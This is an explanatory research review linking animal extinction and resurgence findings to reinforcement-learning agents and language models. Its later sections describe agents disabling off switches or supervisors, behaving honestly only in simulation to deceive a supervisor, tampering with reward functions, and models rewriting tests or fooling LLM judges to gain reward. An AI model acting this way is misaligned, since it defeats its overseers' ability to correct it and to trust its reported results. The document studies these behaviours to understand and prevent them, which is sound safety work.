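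Resurgence is a practical problem in treating destructive behaviour such as aggression and self-injury. Therapists teach a patient to ask for whatever the behaviour used to obtain, and they stop providing it in response to the behaviour. They then grant the requests less and less often, because parents cannot grant every request at home. Briggs and colleagues reviewed 25 courses of this treatment in 20 people, most of them children. Destructive behaviour resurged at least once in 19 of the 25 courses (76%), but after only 47 of the 111 reductions in reward (42%). Where it resurged, its peak rate rose on average from 13% to 66% of its level before treatment.

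The criterion was lenient, though. Briggs and colleagues counted a resurgence if the rate of destructive behaviour in any of the first three sessions after a reduction exceeded the highest rate in the last five sessions before it. If the rates fluctuated at random, the highest of the eight would fall in the last three sessions 37.5% of the time. The actual percentage would be lower because many sessions had no destructive behaviour and ties did not count, but random fluctuation probably still accounts for some of the 47.

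### Why rapid return counts against unlearning

Suppose extinction has lowered an action's estimated value $Q$ from 1 to 0.1. If the agent then does nothing for two days, the value-learning rule leaves $Q$ at 0.1, so the agent should respond no more than it did when extinction ended. The students in the shooting game, however, responded at least twice as often. The rule also predicts that relearning takes about as long as the original learning, but Cochran and Cisler (2019) point out in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* that extinguished responses come back quickly, sometimes after a single unannounced delivery of the original outcome. Extinction must therefore have left some of the original learning in place.

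Renewal is easier to fit into a value-learning rule. If the agent keeps separate values for each setting, extinction under one light leaves the values under another light unchanged. But the pigeons at first carried the learned response over into the new light, which separate values alone would not predict. The rule therefore has to let learning generalise to a new setting and then change there without changing in every other setting.

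Resurgence is very weak evidence against simple value learning, which can produce it. As in the earlier example, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value returns to the old action once the alternative's estimate falls below the old action's. The old action was never fully extinguished, because the agent stopped trying it as soon as something better was available.

An experiment with rats suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, rewarded 49 rats for pressing a lever, which they did about 47 times a minute. For the next 13 sessions, the researchers rewarded a second lever instead, but for some groups every other session had no reward for either lever. When the researchers finally withdrew all reward, rats that had always earned food from the second lever went back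 to the first. Rats whose unrewarded sessions lasted 30 minutes, the same as the rewarded ones, did not press the first lever significantly more than before, and neither did rats whose unrewarded sessions grew from 5 to 30 minutes. Unrewarded sessions that always lasted 5 minutes did not clearly reduce the return to the first lever.

Shahan and colleagues favour the explanation that the rats given unrewarded sessions learned that when the second lever produces nothing, neither does the first. If those sessions had instead worked by lowering the value of the first lever further, these rats would probably have made more unrewarded presses on it. The total number of presses during this phase did not differ significantly between groups, although each group had only nine or ten rats.

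### Inferring that the situation has changed

In 2007, Redish and colleagues proposed a model in which old learning survives because the agent stops using it. In Cochran and Cisler's summary, the agent learns how well each cue predicts reward while also working out which situation it is in, and it stores separate values for each situation. When reward stops, the agent's predictions keep failing by a wide margin, and it treats this as evidence of a new situation. It learns low values there, so the behaviour stops, but the old values don't change. If something suggests that the old situation is back, such as a reward or the original room, the agent uses the old values again and the behaviour returns without relearning.

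Cochran and Cisler developed a later version in which the agent can be unsure which situation it is in. For a single cue, and leaving out a term that adjusts the learning rate from trial to trial, the update is

$$V_l \leftarrow V_l + \alpha\,p_l\,(r - V_l)$$

where $V_l$ is the reward the agent expects in situation $l$ and $p_l$ is its belief that it is in that situation. Suppose the old situation has a value of 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$. If the agent is certain that it is still there, a missing reward lowers the value by 0.1. If its belief has fallen to 5%, the same missing reward lowers the value by only 0.005.

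The model explains spontaneous recovery by letting beliefs fade during a break. With $L$ possible situations, a gap of length $T$ changes each belief to

$$(1-\gamma)^{T-1}\,p_l + \frac{1-(1-\gamma)^{T-1}}{L}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how readily the agent expects situations to change. With two situations, $\gamma = 0.01$ and a gap of 100, a 5% belief in the old situation grows to 33%. The agent now expects more reward than it did when extinction ended, although it has learned nothing in between. A visible change of surroundings makes all situations equally likely at once, which produces renewal.

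Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested a prediction of this kind of theory in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*. They call the inferred situations latent causes, meaning hidden conditions that the animal supposes are producing what it observes. A sudden change leads the animal to infer a new cause and leaves the old memory unchanged. If the outcome disappears gradually, each stage resembles the one before, so the animal should keep attributing events to the original cause and revise the original memory, and less of the fear should then return.

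The experiment used fear rather than reward. Rats heard a tone three times, and each tone ended with a shock to the feet. The next day, all the rats heard 24 more tones. One group received no shocks with these tones. A gradual group received shocks with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. A reverse group received them with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the shocks became more frequent before stopping. No group received a shock with the last nine tones. The researchers measured how much of each tone the rats spent frozen. They tested some rats 30 days later. They gave others two shocks without a tone the day after extinction and tested them a day after that.

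| Group | Freezing at end of extinction | 30 days later | Freezing at end of extinction (second experiment) | After two reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks stopped at once | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Shocks became rarer | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Shocks became more frequent, then stopped | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

The gradual and reverse groups received the same number of shocks, so the difference between them comes from the timing. The experiment with reminder shocks provides stronger evidence than the 30-day experiment, where fear rose by only four percentage points in the group whose shocks stopped at once, so there was little recovery to prevent. But the result with reminder shocks partly reflects fear of the box, because the groups also differed in how much they froze before the tone began.

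One day after extinction in the 30-day experiment, the rats whose shocks had stopped abruptly froze less than the other two groups, so testing only at that point would have made the wrong method look best.

The effect may not be limited to fear. Gershman and colleagues cite an experiment by Bouton and colleagues in which gradually reducing reward also slowed relearning. But when Kehoe and White gradually weakened an unpleasant stimulus for rabbits, the learned response still recovered between sessions. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the animal may experience even small steps in intensity as abrupt changes, but they had not tested this.

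Old learning can also survive without any inference about situations. Donoso and colleagues modelled their pigeons with a network that has two kinds of connection from the picture and the light to each key. Reward strengthens excitatory connections and missing reward strengthens inhibitory ones, but neither weakens the other kind. During extinction, inhibition of the learned key builds up until the simulated bird, helped by random noise, sometimes chooses the other key. That choice goes unrewarded too, and if both keys end up inhibited, the bird does not respond. Restoring the original light removes the inhibition that came from the extinction light, so the bird can choose the learned key again. The model explains renewal and the switch to the other key more simply than inference does, but it does not explain spontaneous recovery because it has no process that runs during a break.

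### Why intermittent reward makes behaviour last longer

After reward stops, animals often keep up a behaviour for longer if it had earned reward only some of the time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, and it contradicts the simple value-learning rule.

Inferring the situation explains the effect easily. An animal that has always been rewarded can notice a change after a single failure, while one that has often gone unrewarded needs more evidence. To illustrate, suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that reward has stopped for good and a 99% chance that it still comes with probability $p$. After $n$ failures in a row, the odds that it has stopped are

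$$\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{1}{(1-p)^n}$$

If reward used to come 99% of the time, a single failure makes it slightly more likely than not that reward has stopped. If reward came half the time, it takes seven failures, and if it came 10% of the time, 44. Gershman and colleagues report that Redish and colleagues demonstrated this effect in a reinforcement learning agent that told situations apart by how long it had gone without reward. They also predict that intermittent reward should reduce spontaneous recovery, because the animal would not treat extinction as a separate situation.

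The evidence is less consistent when the same animal or person experiences both reliable and intermittent reward. *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) compares two similar experiments with opposite results. In one, by Kruse and Overmier, rats heard one of two sounds and then chose between two levers, with a different lever correct for each sound. Ten presses on the correct lever always earned food after one sound and earned it half the time after the other. Once the food stopped, the rats persisted longer with the lever that had earned food half the time.

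In the other experiment, by Svartdal, people saw one of two colours and then a sequence of two button presses on a screen. They had to enter the opposite sequence. The computer confirmed correct answers more reliably after one colour than after the other. When these confirmations stopped, people persisted longer after the colour with the more reliable feedback.

Lowe and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which the agent learns to expect both rewards and missing rewards, and either expectation can prompt a response. Kruse and Overmier's rats initially expected missing rewards only after the half-rewarded sound, so they associated that expectation with the lever that was correct for that sound. Once all food stopped, they expected missing rewards after both sounds, which prompted them to press that lever even after the other sound, when it was wrong. In Svartdal's task, the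 same rule was correct for both colours, so expecting no reward could not favour one colour over the other.

If this is right, some of the persistence in the rat experiment came from one response taking over the other's trials. However, Lowe and colleagues chose the two experiments because they conflicted and built the model to reproduce both, so its fit to them is not independent evidence. The experiments also used different species, rats and people, although researchers have found both patterns in each.

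People's inferences about the situation could explain part of Svartdal's result. When the reliable colour suddenly stops producing feedback, a person may conclude that feedback has stopped for both colours and give up on the unreliable one sooner. That would weaken the usual effect but would not explain why the response to the reliable colour lasted longer.

### Long training and habits

The length of the rewarded period can matter as well as how regularly reward came. Animals are slower to give up a behaviour after extensive training, and psychologists often attribute this to habit. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, reproduced the effect in an artificial agent made of two recurrent neural networks. One network sets the agent's actual policy, $\pi$. The other learns a simpler reference policy, $\pi_0$, which plays the part of habit. Training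 maximises

$$E_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\big[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)\big]$$

where $R$ is reward, $L(\pi_0)$ measures how complex the reference policy is, and $L(\pi \mid \pi_0)$ measures how far the actual policy departs from it. This last term works like the KL penalty described earlier, except that here the reference learns along with the agent.

In the simulation, the agent first earned reward by taking a particular action. Reward then became independent of that action. The longer the first phase lasted, the more slowly the agent gave the action up. Early in training, only the actual policy favours the action, and it can change quickly. With more training, the reference policy also comes to favour the action, and the penalty for departing from the reference policy then discourages the agent from giving the action up. When the researchers disabled the reference network, longer training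 slowed the agent less.

This test is not quite extinction, because reward kept coming whatever the agent did. Moskovitz and colleagues also aimed to match the general pattern in animals rather than exact rates. In a separate task with two options whose rewards drifted over time, their agent repeated its earlier choices more than a standard reinforcement learning agent did, as rats tend to.

### What artificial learners have shown

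Direct tests of these effects in deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, are hard to find. The overtraining simulation by Moskovitz and colleagues comes closest. It used a standard policy-gradient algorithm, but the slowdown depends on a learned reference policy that they added. Redish and colleagues' demonstration that intermittent reward prolongs a behaviour also depends on an added feature, the agent's ability to tell situations apart. Spisak and colleagues' network sometimes shows a burst, but it does not learn from reward.

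The evidence for the other effects comes from models designed to explain animal behaviour. Cochran and Cisler's simulations reproduce rapid return after extinction, Donoso and colleagues' network addresses renewal, and Shahan and colleagues fitted a mathematical theory of resurgence to data from their rats. None of this is evidence that an artificial agent feels anything when reward stops. One theory attributes persistence in animals to frustration, but the simulations here need only stored values, beliefs and predictions.

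An ordinary trained network's weights do not change while it is switched off, so a two-day break should not cause spontaneous recovery unless its input also changes. Renewal is more plausible, because the network's behaviour depends on its input and training in one setting may not carry over fully to another.

Resurgence would depend on the training algorithm. Under plain GRPO, withdrawing all reward could not bring the old behaviour back, because the agent would have nothing to learn from. The old behaviour could return if it had started to earn reward again while the replacement still earned reward occasionally, but then the agent would be learning from new reward. Wu and Tang observed models returning to rewriting tests, which resembles resurgence, but the models' earlier attempts had mostly failed, so there was no well-rewarded behaviour to extinguish.

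## When does an agent gain by acting on the block itself?

In the learning rules and animal models above, the agent can only respond to a block. Some agents can also act on the block itself. A robot might reach its own off switch, and a coding agent might edit the program that scores it. The agent gains if this brings more reward than leaving the block in place. Whether a learning agent discovers this depends largely on whether its update rule accounts for the block's effects.

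### Overridden actions in a small grid

Langlois and Everitt define a modified-action Markov decision process, in which the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose. It has the usual states, actions, rewards, discount factor and probabilities of moving between states, plus the function $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ introduced earlier, which gives the probability of each executed action. Because this function depends on the agent's whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in other states before letting it act in the current one.

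In an invented example, a corridor has a start cell, a middle cell and a goal, plus a button in a cell beside the start. Reaching the goal brings a reward of 10, and each step of delay multiplies that by 0.9. When the agent tries to move from the middle cell to the goal, half the time a supervisor replaces the move with a halt, which ends the attempt with no reward. Stepping on the button disables the supervisor but adds two moves.

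With no supervisor, the direct route is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and the detour $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. The supervisor cuts the direct route's value to 4.5 and leaves the detour's at 7.29, so the agent now earns more by pressing the button.

An agent learns these values by working backwards from the goal. In tasks with several steps, the value-learning rule becomes

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

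where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ an action there. Algorithms differ in which $a'$ they use. Q-learning uses the action with the highest value. Sarsa uses the agent's next action, which becomes ambiguous once a supervisor can replace it. Langlois and Everitt therefore define two versions: Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was executed, and Virtual Sarsa draws one from the agent's own policy. They also consider evolution strategies, which try out variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward.

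| Algorithm | Value carried back from the middle cell | Direct route | Via the button | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10, the best action | 9 | 7.29 | Goes straight |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10, the action the policy would choose | 9 | 7.29 | Goes straight |
| Empirical Sarsa | 5, the average of 10 and 0 | 4.5 | 7.29 | Presses the button |
| Evolution strategies | None; compares total rewards | 4.5 | 7.29 | Presses the button |

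The Q-learning agent learns that being halted is worth 0, but it still values the move to the goal at 10. It therefore keeps heading for the goal despite the halts, and earns an average reward of 4.5. The Empirical Sarsa agent learns to press the button when the supervisor halts it more than 19% of the time.

Langlois and Everitt prove in general that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody overrode the agent. Empirical Sarsa takes account of future overrides but ignores the one it faces now, and it may have no stable solution. Direct reward maximisation, the objective of evolution strategies, favours the best policy given the override. Earlier researchers had suspected that the difference lay between on-policy algorithms, which learn the value of the policy they follow, and off-policy ones, which can learn about another. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample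 because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

Whether the agent acts on the block depends as much on how its moves are recorded as on the algorithm. Suppose the log records "moved to the goal" even when the supervisor halted the agent. Q-learning then gives that move a value of 5, the direct route falls to 4.5, and the Q-learning agent presses the button too. This happens because the algorithm now treats the supervisor as part of the environment, like a slippery floor.

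### Hiding from the supervisor

An agent can avoid an override by steering towards states where the override matters less, for example by disabling an off switch, or by changing its policy so that the supervisor sees no reason to step in. Langlois and Everitt built an environment that separates these two strategies. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, these earn 2 and 3. Before a real attempt, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent receives a reward of −3.

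Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs:

- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere. The supervisor kept catching them, for an average reward of −2.6.
- Empirical Sarsa also exploited the flaw everywhere but chose simulation, where nobody intervenes. That averages 0.6.
- Evolution strategies completed the task honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, which averages 2.7.

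An agent that chose reality and always did the task honestly would average 1.8. The only algorithm that scored higher did so by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the lowest-scoring agents may be preferable here, because their failures show the designers that the reward is flawed.

Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In a second test, an agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, which then made many of its actions random. The two algorithms that left an off switch alone drank the whisky, while the two that disabled the switch avoided the whisky. In both tests, something overrides the actions the agent chooses, and each algorithm either takes overrides into account when it learns or ignores them.

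### What safe interruptibility guarantees

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) had earlier studied the special case where a human sometimes takes control. Its motivating example is a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human shuts it down and carries it in. If the robot learns from these interruptions as though they were part of the task, it has more reason to stay inside, so the interruptions change its behavior even though it hasn't disabled anything.

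They model an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy imposed on it during an interruption, $I(s)$ measures how readily an interruption starts in state $s$, and $\theta_t$ caps the probability of interruption at time $t$. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a sequence of caps rising towards 1 under which its own policy still becomes optimal for a world without further interruptions.

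Q-learning meets this definition, but Sarsa does not. The proof for Sarsa uses two states and a discount factor of 0.5. Without interruptions, always taking action $a$ earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 2. But $a$ leads to a second state where an interruption can force a step that earns nothing. If that happens at least half the time, always taking $a$ is worth less than 1.75. Action $b$ earns 0.9 and stays in the first state, where there are no interruptions, so repeating it is worth 1.8. Sarsa therefore learns to repeat $b$, although $a$ is better for the task. Virtual Sarsa changes the update to draw the next action from the agent's own policy, which makes Sarsa safely interruptible.

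These results require a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, with bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink at a suitable speed. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often while its policy becomes greedy, settling on the highest-valued action, so interruptions cannot be certain from the start. In the corridor, a supervisor who always halted the agent would keep it from learning that the move to the goal is worth 10. One schedule that works caps the probability of interruption at $1 - 1/\log t$, which is about 93% by the millionth step.

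Orseau and Armstrong also construct an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, and show that it can be safely interruptible in a weaker, long-run average sense. This is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. No computer could run this agent, so the result gives little evidence about which agents developers will build. The definition of safe interruptibility also assumes a correct reward function, and it covers what the agent learns in the limit rather than what it may do while it is still learning.

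### Changing the reward function or its inputs

An agent may also be able to act on the process that computes its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two forms of this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Reward function tampering changes the rule that turns information about the world into a reward, and input tampering changes that information. A coding agent that rewrites its tests is tampering with the reward function, while one whose program prints a fake test report for the scorer to read is tampering with the input. Recognising the test inputs is neither, because it exploits a flaw in the rule without changing the rule or its inputs.

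In their terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event raises the agent's observed reward. They look for such goals by drawing causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to those it affects. An agent can have an incentive to change a variable for its effect on reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of the agent's actions, through that variable, to its reward. Such a chain shows only that the incentive is possible.

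Their running example is a grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

The designers want +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the reward function starts with the signs reversed. Walking over the user's cell corrects it. Walking over either of two other cells flips the sign of one parameter. With one diamond and two rocks, the corrected function gives at most 1 per step and the faulty one at most 2. An agent that sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything gets 3.

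| What the agent optimises | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will observe | Sets both parameters to +1, collects everything |
| Its current reward function, allowing for how a later change would alter its own actions | Avoids the user, collects rocks |
| Its current reward function, ignoring that effect | Neither avoids the user nor touches the parameters, and collects diamonds after the correction |
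| The intended function, with the user's input as evidence about it | Visits the user early if it knows the correction is trustworthy, then collects diamonds |
| The function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The second and third agents both judge future outcomes by their current reward function, so neither gains from switching to one that gives more reward. The second agent foresees that a corrected function would make it remove its rocks, which counts as a loss under its current function. It therefore protects the faulty function. The third agent plans as if its current function will govern all its later actions, so it has no reason to prevent the correction or bring it about. The same approach makes Q-learning safely interruptible.

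Agents built on the last two designs can plan for a correction without resisting it. But they have an incentive to gather information, and might do so in undesirable ways, such as interrogating the user.

These definitions imply that if the designers withdraw all reward, an agent that maximises observed reward gains from any change that restores a positive reward, because it earns nothing by leaving the function alone. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent has nothing to gain if the function already gives the maximum reward everywhere. An agent that judges outcomes by its current function has no reason to undo the withdrawal afterwards, since a function that is zero everywhere ranks all outcomes equally. The version of this agent that foresees changes to its own behaviour may still have a reason to prevent the withdrawal beforehand.

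The guarantees for judging by the current reward function depend on the assumptions that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that it scores states of the world rather than itself. For the second agent, the function must also carry no information about how the world works. The first assumption fails if, for example, people can read the function and use it to decide whether to cooperate.

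None of these five designs removes input tampering by itself. In another version of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward function counts them as diamonds. One remedy bases reward on the whole history of actions and observations, which would reveal the taping. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but the simplest one just rewards following that policy, so its designer would already need to know the solution. A second remedy bases reward on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, since an agent that has just taped up a picture of a diamond has no reason to believe the diamond is real. This works only if the reward function reads those beliefs correctly and the agent has no reason to change how it forms them.

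### Zero reward and unobserved reward

The incentive to act on a block also depends on how the agent interprets a missing reward. In the monitored decision processes of Parisi and colleagues, the environment may produce a reward that the agent doesn't see. According to *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025), an ordinary decision process is the special case where the monitor shows every reward without penalizing the agent.

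Suppose an action has always earned a reward of 1, and then the monitor stops reporting rewards. An agent that records each unreported reward as zero lowers its estimate of the action's value with every try, as in extinction, while an agent that treats the reward as unknown keeps its estimate at 1.

The two agents also value the monitor differently. Suppose a coin gives a reward of 1, and pressing a button makes that reward visible but subtracts 0.2. To the agent that treats an unseen reward as zero, the coin seems worth 0.8 with the button and nothing without it, so it presses every time, even after it has learned what the coin is worth. The other agent's objective still counts the coin's reward when it is unseen, so that agent stops pressing once it has learned the coin's value, because each further press would only lose 0.2.

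Treating an absent reward signal as missing data also has a weakness. Parisi and colleagues proposed that the agent learn a model of reward from the rewards it has seen and use the model's estimates where rewards are hidden. If the designers cut off the reward and the monitor together, such an agent has no evidence of the change and carries on as before. Plentiful visible rewards also don't make up for a hidden one. In a version of their two-coin corridor, every empty cell carried a visible penalty that grew with distance from the large coin. An agent with optimistic estimates still took the small coin, because that ended the penalties sooner.

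The same choice arises in training a language model. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts pass and the scores of the other 8 never arrive. If the system counts the missing scores as zero, GRPO gives the passes an advantage of 1 and the unscored attempts −1, even if they were just as good. If it drops the unscored attempts, the remaining scores are all equal, so the model learns nothing from them. Dropping unscored attempts can also teach a model to avoid being scored when it is likely to fail, as Cursor found with Composer's broken tool calls.

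### How far this applies to language models

Most of these results concern small problems, and those about Q-learning and Sarsa apply to agents that store a separate value for every action in every state. A language model rarely processes the same long text twice, so it cannot try every action in every state repeatedly. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible, and GRPO is one of these methods.

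GRPO scores whole attempts, which is some reason to expect it to behave more like evolution strategies than like Q-learning. When a supervising program refuses a coding agent's command, training usually treats the command the model wrote as its action and the refusal as the environment's reply. Even Q-learning learns to press the button when actions are recorded this way. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts work normally, and 6 of those fail because the supervisor stops them while the other 6 pass. The remaining 4 attempts disable the supervisor first, and all pass. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.77 and each failure −1.29. Normal work therefore averages −0.26 and disabling the supervisor averages 0.77, so the update favours disabling it. This only happens if some attempts already disable the supervisor and nothing penalises doing so.

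Large networks can learn to get around an override. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a second network screened an agent's actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the second network. Coding agents can edit their own tests, so Everitt and colleagues' 2019 claim that reinforcement learning agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering is out of date for them.

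The causal analysis shows which actions would raise the quantity that training optimises, but Everitt and colleagues set aside whether a trained network comes to pursue that quantity. A model might disable a supervisor because similar actions earned reward in training, even if it has no representation of reward. Once a model's weights are fixed, the form of the training update can affect its behaviour only through habits learned during training.

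## When one paying route closes during training, what takes its place?

When an exploit stops earning reward during training, a language model shifts towards other behaviours it already tries that earn more. These can include solving the task honestly, but in several experiments the model shifted to another exploit because honest attempts succeeded too rarely to earn as much.

### When honest work rarely pays

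Wu and Tang followed this shift step by step in models that stopped rewriting their tests and later started again. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct (4 billion weights) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (3 billion) on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and code that passed every test earned another 3. The models could also overwrite the function that runs the tests, although the prompt never suggested it. Training ran for 200 steps of GRPO, each using 16 attempts at each of 16 problems.

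| Training steps | Common behaviour | Reward per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 10 | Rewriting the tests with checks that the model's own code fails | 0.5 if the code compiles |
| About 10 to 25 | Trying to solve the problem | 3.5 if correct, otherwise 0.5 if the code compiles |
| From about 25 | Replacing the tests with print statements | 3.5 |

Both models went through these phases with each of five random seeds. The early rewrites failed because they still contained assert statements, which stop a program when a condition is false, and the models' own solutions did not meet those conditions. The later rewrites only printed a message, so any solution passed.

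Honest attempts earned little reward in the meantime. When Wu and Tang trained the same models without write access, Phi ended up solving 15.2% of LeetCode test problems and Llama 6.8%. At those rates, an honest attempt earns an average reward of at most about 0.96 for Phi and 0.70 for Llama, compared with 3.5 for a rewrite that always passes.

Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase improved the models' understanding of what passes, which made their rewrites more effective. But their results can be explained without that improvement. If the models occasionally wrote a print-only rewrite from the start, training would have reinforced it anyway, like the rare exploit in the three-route illustration.

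Two further experiments suggest that the models went back to rewriting tests because honest reward was scarce. On a mix of easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving honestly and never went back to rewriting tests, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10 of the 256 attempts. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to rewriting. This experiment isolates the effect of honest reward better than the one with easier problems, because the limit changed neither the problems nor the exploit.

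Phi stayed honest on the easier mix, but it might not have in a longer run, because overwriting the tests would still have earned full reward on every problem.

After training on the harder mix, Phi rewrote the tests on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, did so on 79.0% and 75.2% without Wu and Tang's proposed remedy, a correction to the advantages.

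The exploit also replaced honest solving. When Wu and Tang removed write access at test time, Phi solved only 1.2% of LeetCode problems and Llama 1.9%. On two other sets of programming problems, Phi solved 57.3% and 48.2%, compared with 68.2% and 52.4% for the version trained without write access. So Phi could still program, and training had probably changed mainly how it responded to LeetCode problems.

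### Why a lone success counts for so much

GRPO strengthens an exploit most when every other attempt in its group fails. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains one successful exploit and seven failed honest attempts. By the formula for pass-or-fail scores given earlier, the exploit's advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65. If four of the honest attempts succeed for the same reward, the group has five successes and three failures, and the exploit's advantage falls to $\sqrt{3/5}$, or about 0.77. The four honest solutions each get the same advantage, so together they receive four fifths of the positive total.

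The honest success rate determines how often an exploit is the only rewarded attempt in its group. If the other seven attempts are honest and each succeeds independently 6.8% of the time, which was Llama's rate, all seven fail in 61% of such groups. At a success rate of 50%, all seven fail in fewer than 1%.

*Kevin* (2025) gives the same explanation for a problem in training models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A model with 7 billion weights often copied or called the reference program it was meant to replace. Its own kernels failed, so these attempts were probably the only ones in their groups to receive any reward. The developers switched to a model with 32 billion weights, which started out better at the task.

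Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the effect of difficulty more directly. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems and used a second language model to judge whether each answer was correct. Some judges accept nonsense, and one accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems. The model being trained wrote such strings on its own only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that included them.

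The runs in each of 12 pairs differed only in their problems, which were hard for the model in one run and easy in the other. An exploit took hold only on the hard problems in seven pairs, and only on the easy problems in none. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and almost two thirds of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole result.

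An agent that rarely earns reward by solving tasks honestly won't necessarily learn to exploit them instead. *Investigating reward hacking*, a post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that Qwen models learned to exploit coding tasks very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI's tasks covered 26 types of exploit. Qwen models may have adopted the exploit in Wu and Tang's experiment so readily because that single exploit worked on every problem.

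### Which exploit comes next

If developers close one exploit and honest work still fails, the next exploit to spread depends on how often the model tries each one and how often it succeeds. Lyu and colleagues combine these two rates into a measure called exposure, which estimates before training how many times per step the model will produce a given exploit that the judge accepts. With 256 attempts per step, an exploit that appears in 4% of attempts and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6.

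In all 12 of the main runs where an exploit took hold, the first to do so was the one with the highest exposure. That exploit was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, so a prediction based on testing the judge alone would have been wrong in the other six.

The researchers then repeated four runs with one exploit blocked by a fixed rule, as a developer might patch a known flaw. In all four, an exploit that the rule did not cover took hold. In two of them, the rule blocked the exploit that had previously come first. Another exploit took hold only 10 steps later than the original had in one of these runs and 20 steps later in the other, out of 300 steps.

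In one of those two runs, the replacement was the exploit with the next highest exposure. In the other, that exploit fooled the judge only 30% of the time. The judge had accepted 26% of all answers at the start, so producing the exploit brought little advantage, and the exploit with the third highest exposure became the replacement instead.

Exposure predicts only which exploit spreads first. Once that exploit is common, the average score in each group approaches its success rate, so only a route that succeeds more often can still spread. In four other runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded the model with two exploits, and the rarer one fooled the judge more often. The common one spread first every time. In three runs, the rarer one began to spread 10, 20 and 130 steps later and replaced it before the run ended. In the fourth, the model had stopped producing the rarer exploit by then, so the common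 one stayed.

These runs follow the pattern of the three-route illustration. But the researchers had already trained the exploits into the model, so the runs show which exploit becomes dominant, not how often exploits would arise without that earlier training.

### Rules patched after every exploit

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied what a model does when every successful exploit leads to a new rule against that exploit. Their benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 come from real regulations whose loopholes have since been closed, 20 contain planted loopholes, and 20 move those planted loopholes into fictional worlds.

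The model in training reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out which actions the plan implies, what they lead to and how many points they earn. After each round, the system writes a patch against every loophole that succeeded and includes the patches in the model's next prompt.

In one of the historical systems, the model advised a traveller who earned points for saving on air fares. It proposed "hidden city" tickets, which have a layover at the traveller's real destination, so the traveller can skip the last leg. It also recommended taking only carry-on luggage and not linking frequent flyer accounts to such bookings. This single plan matched nine of the ten amendments on the reference list for that system.

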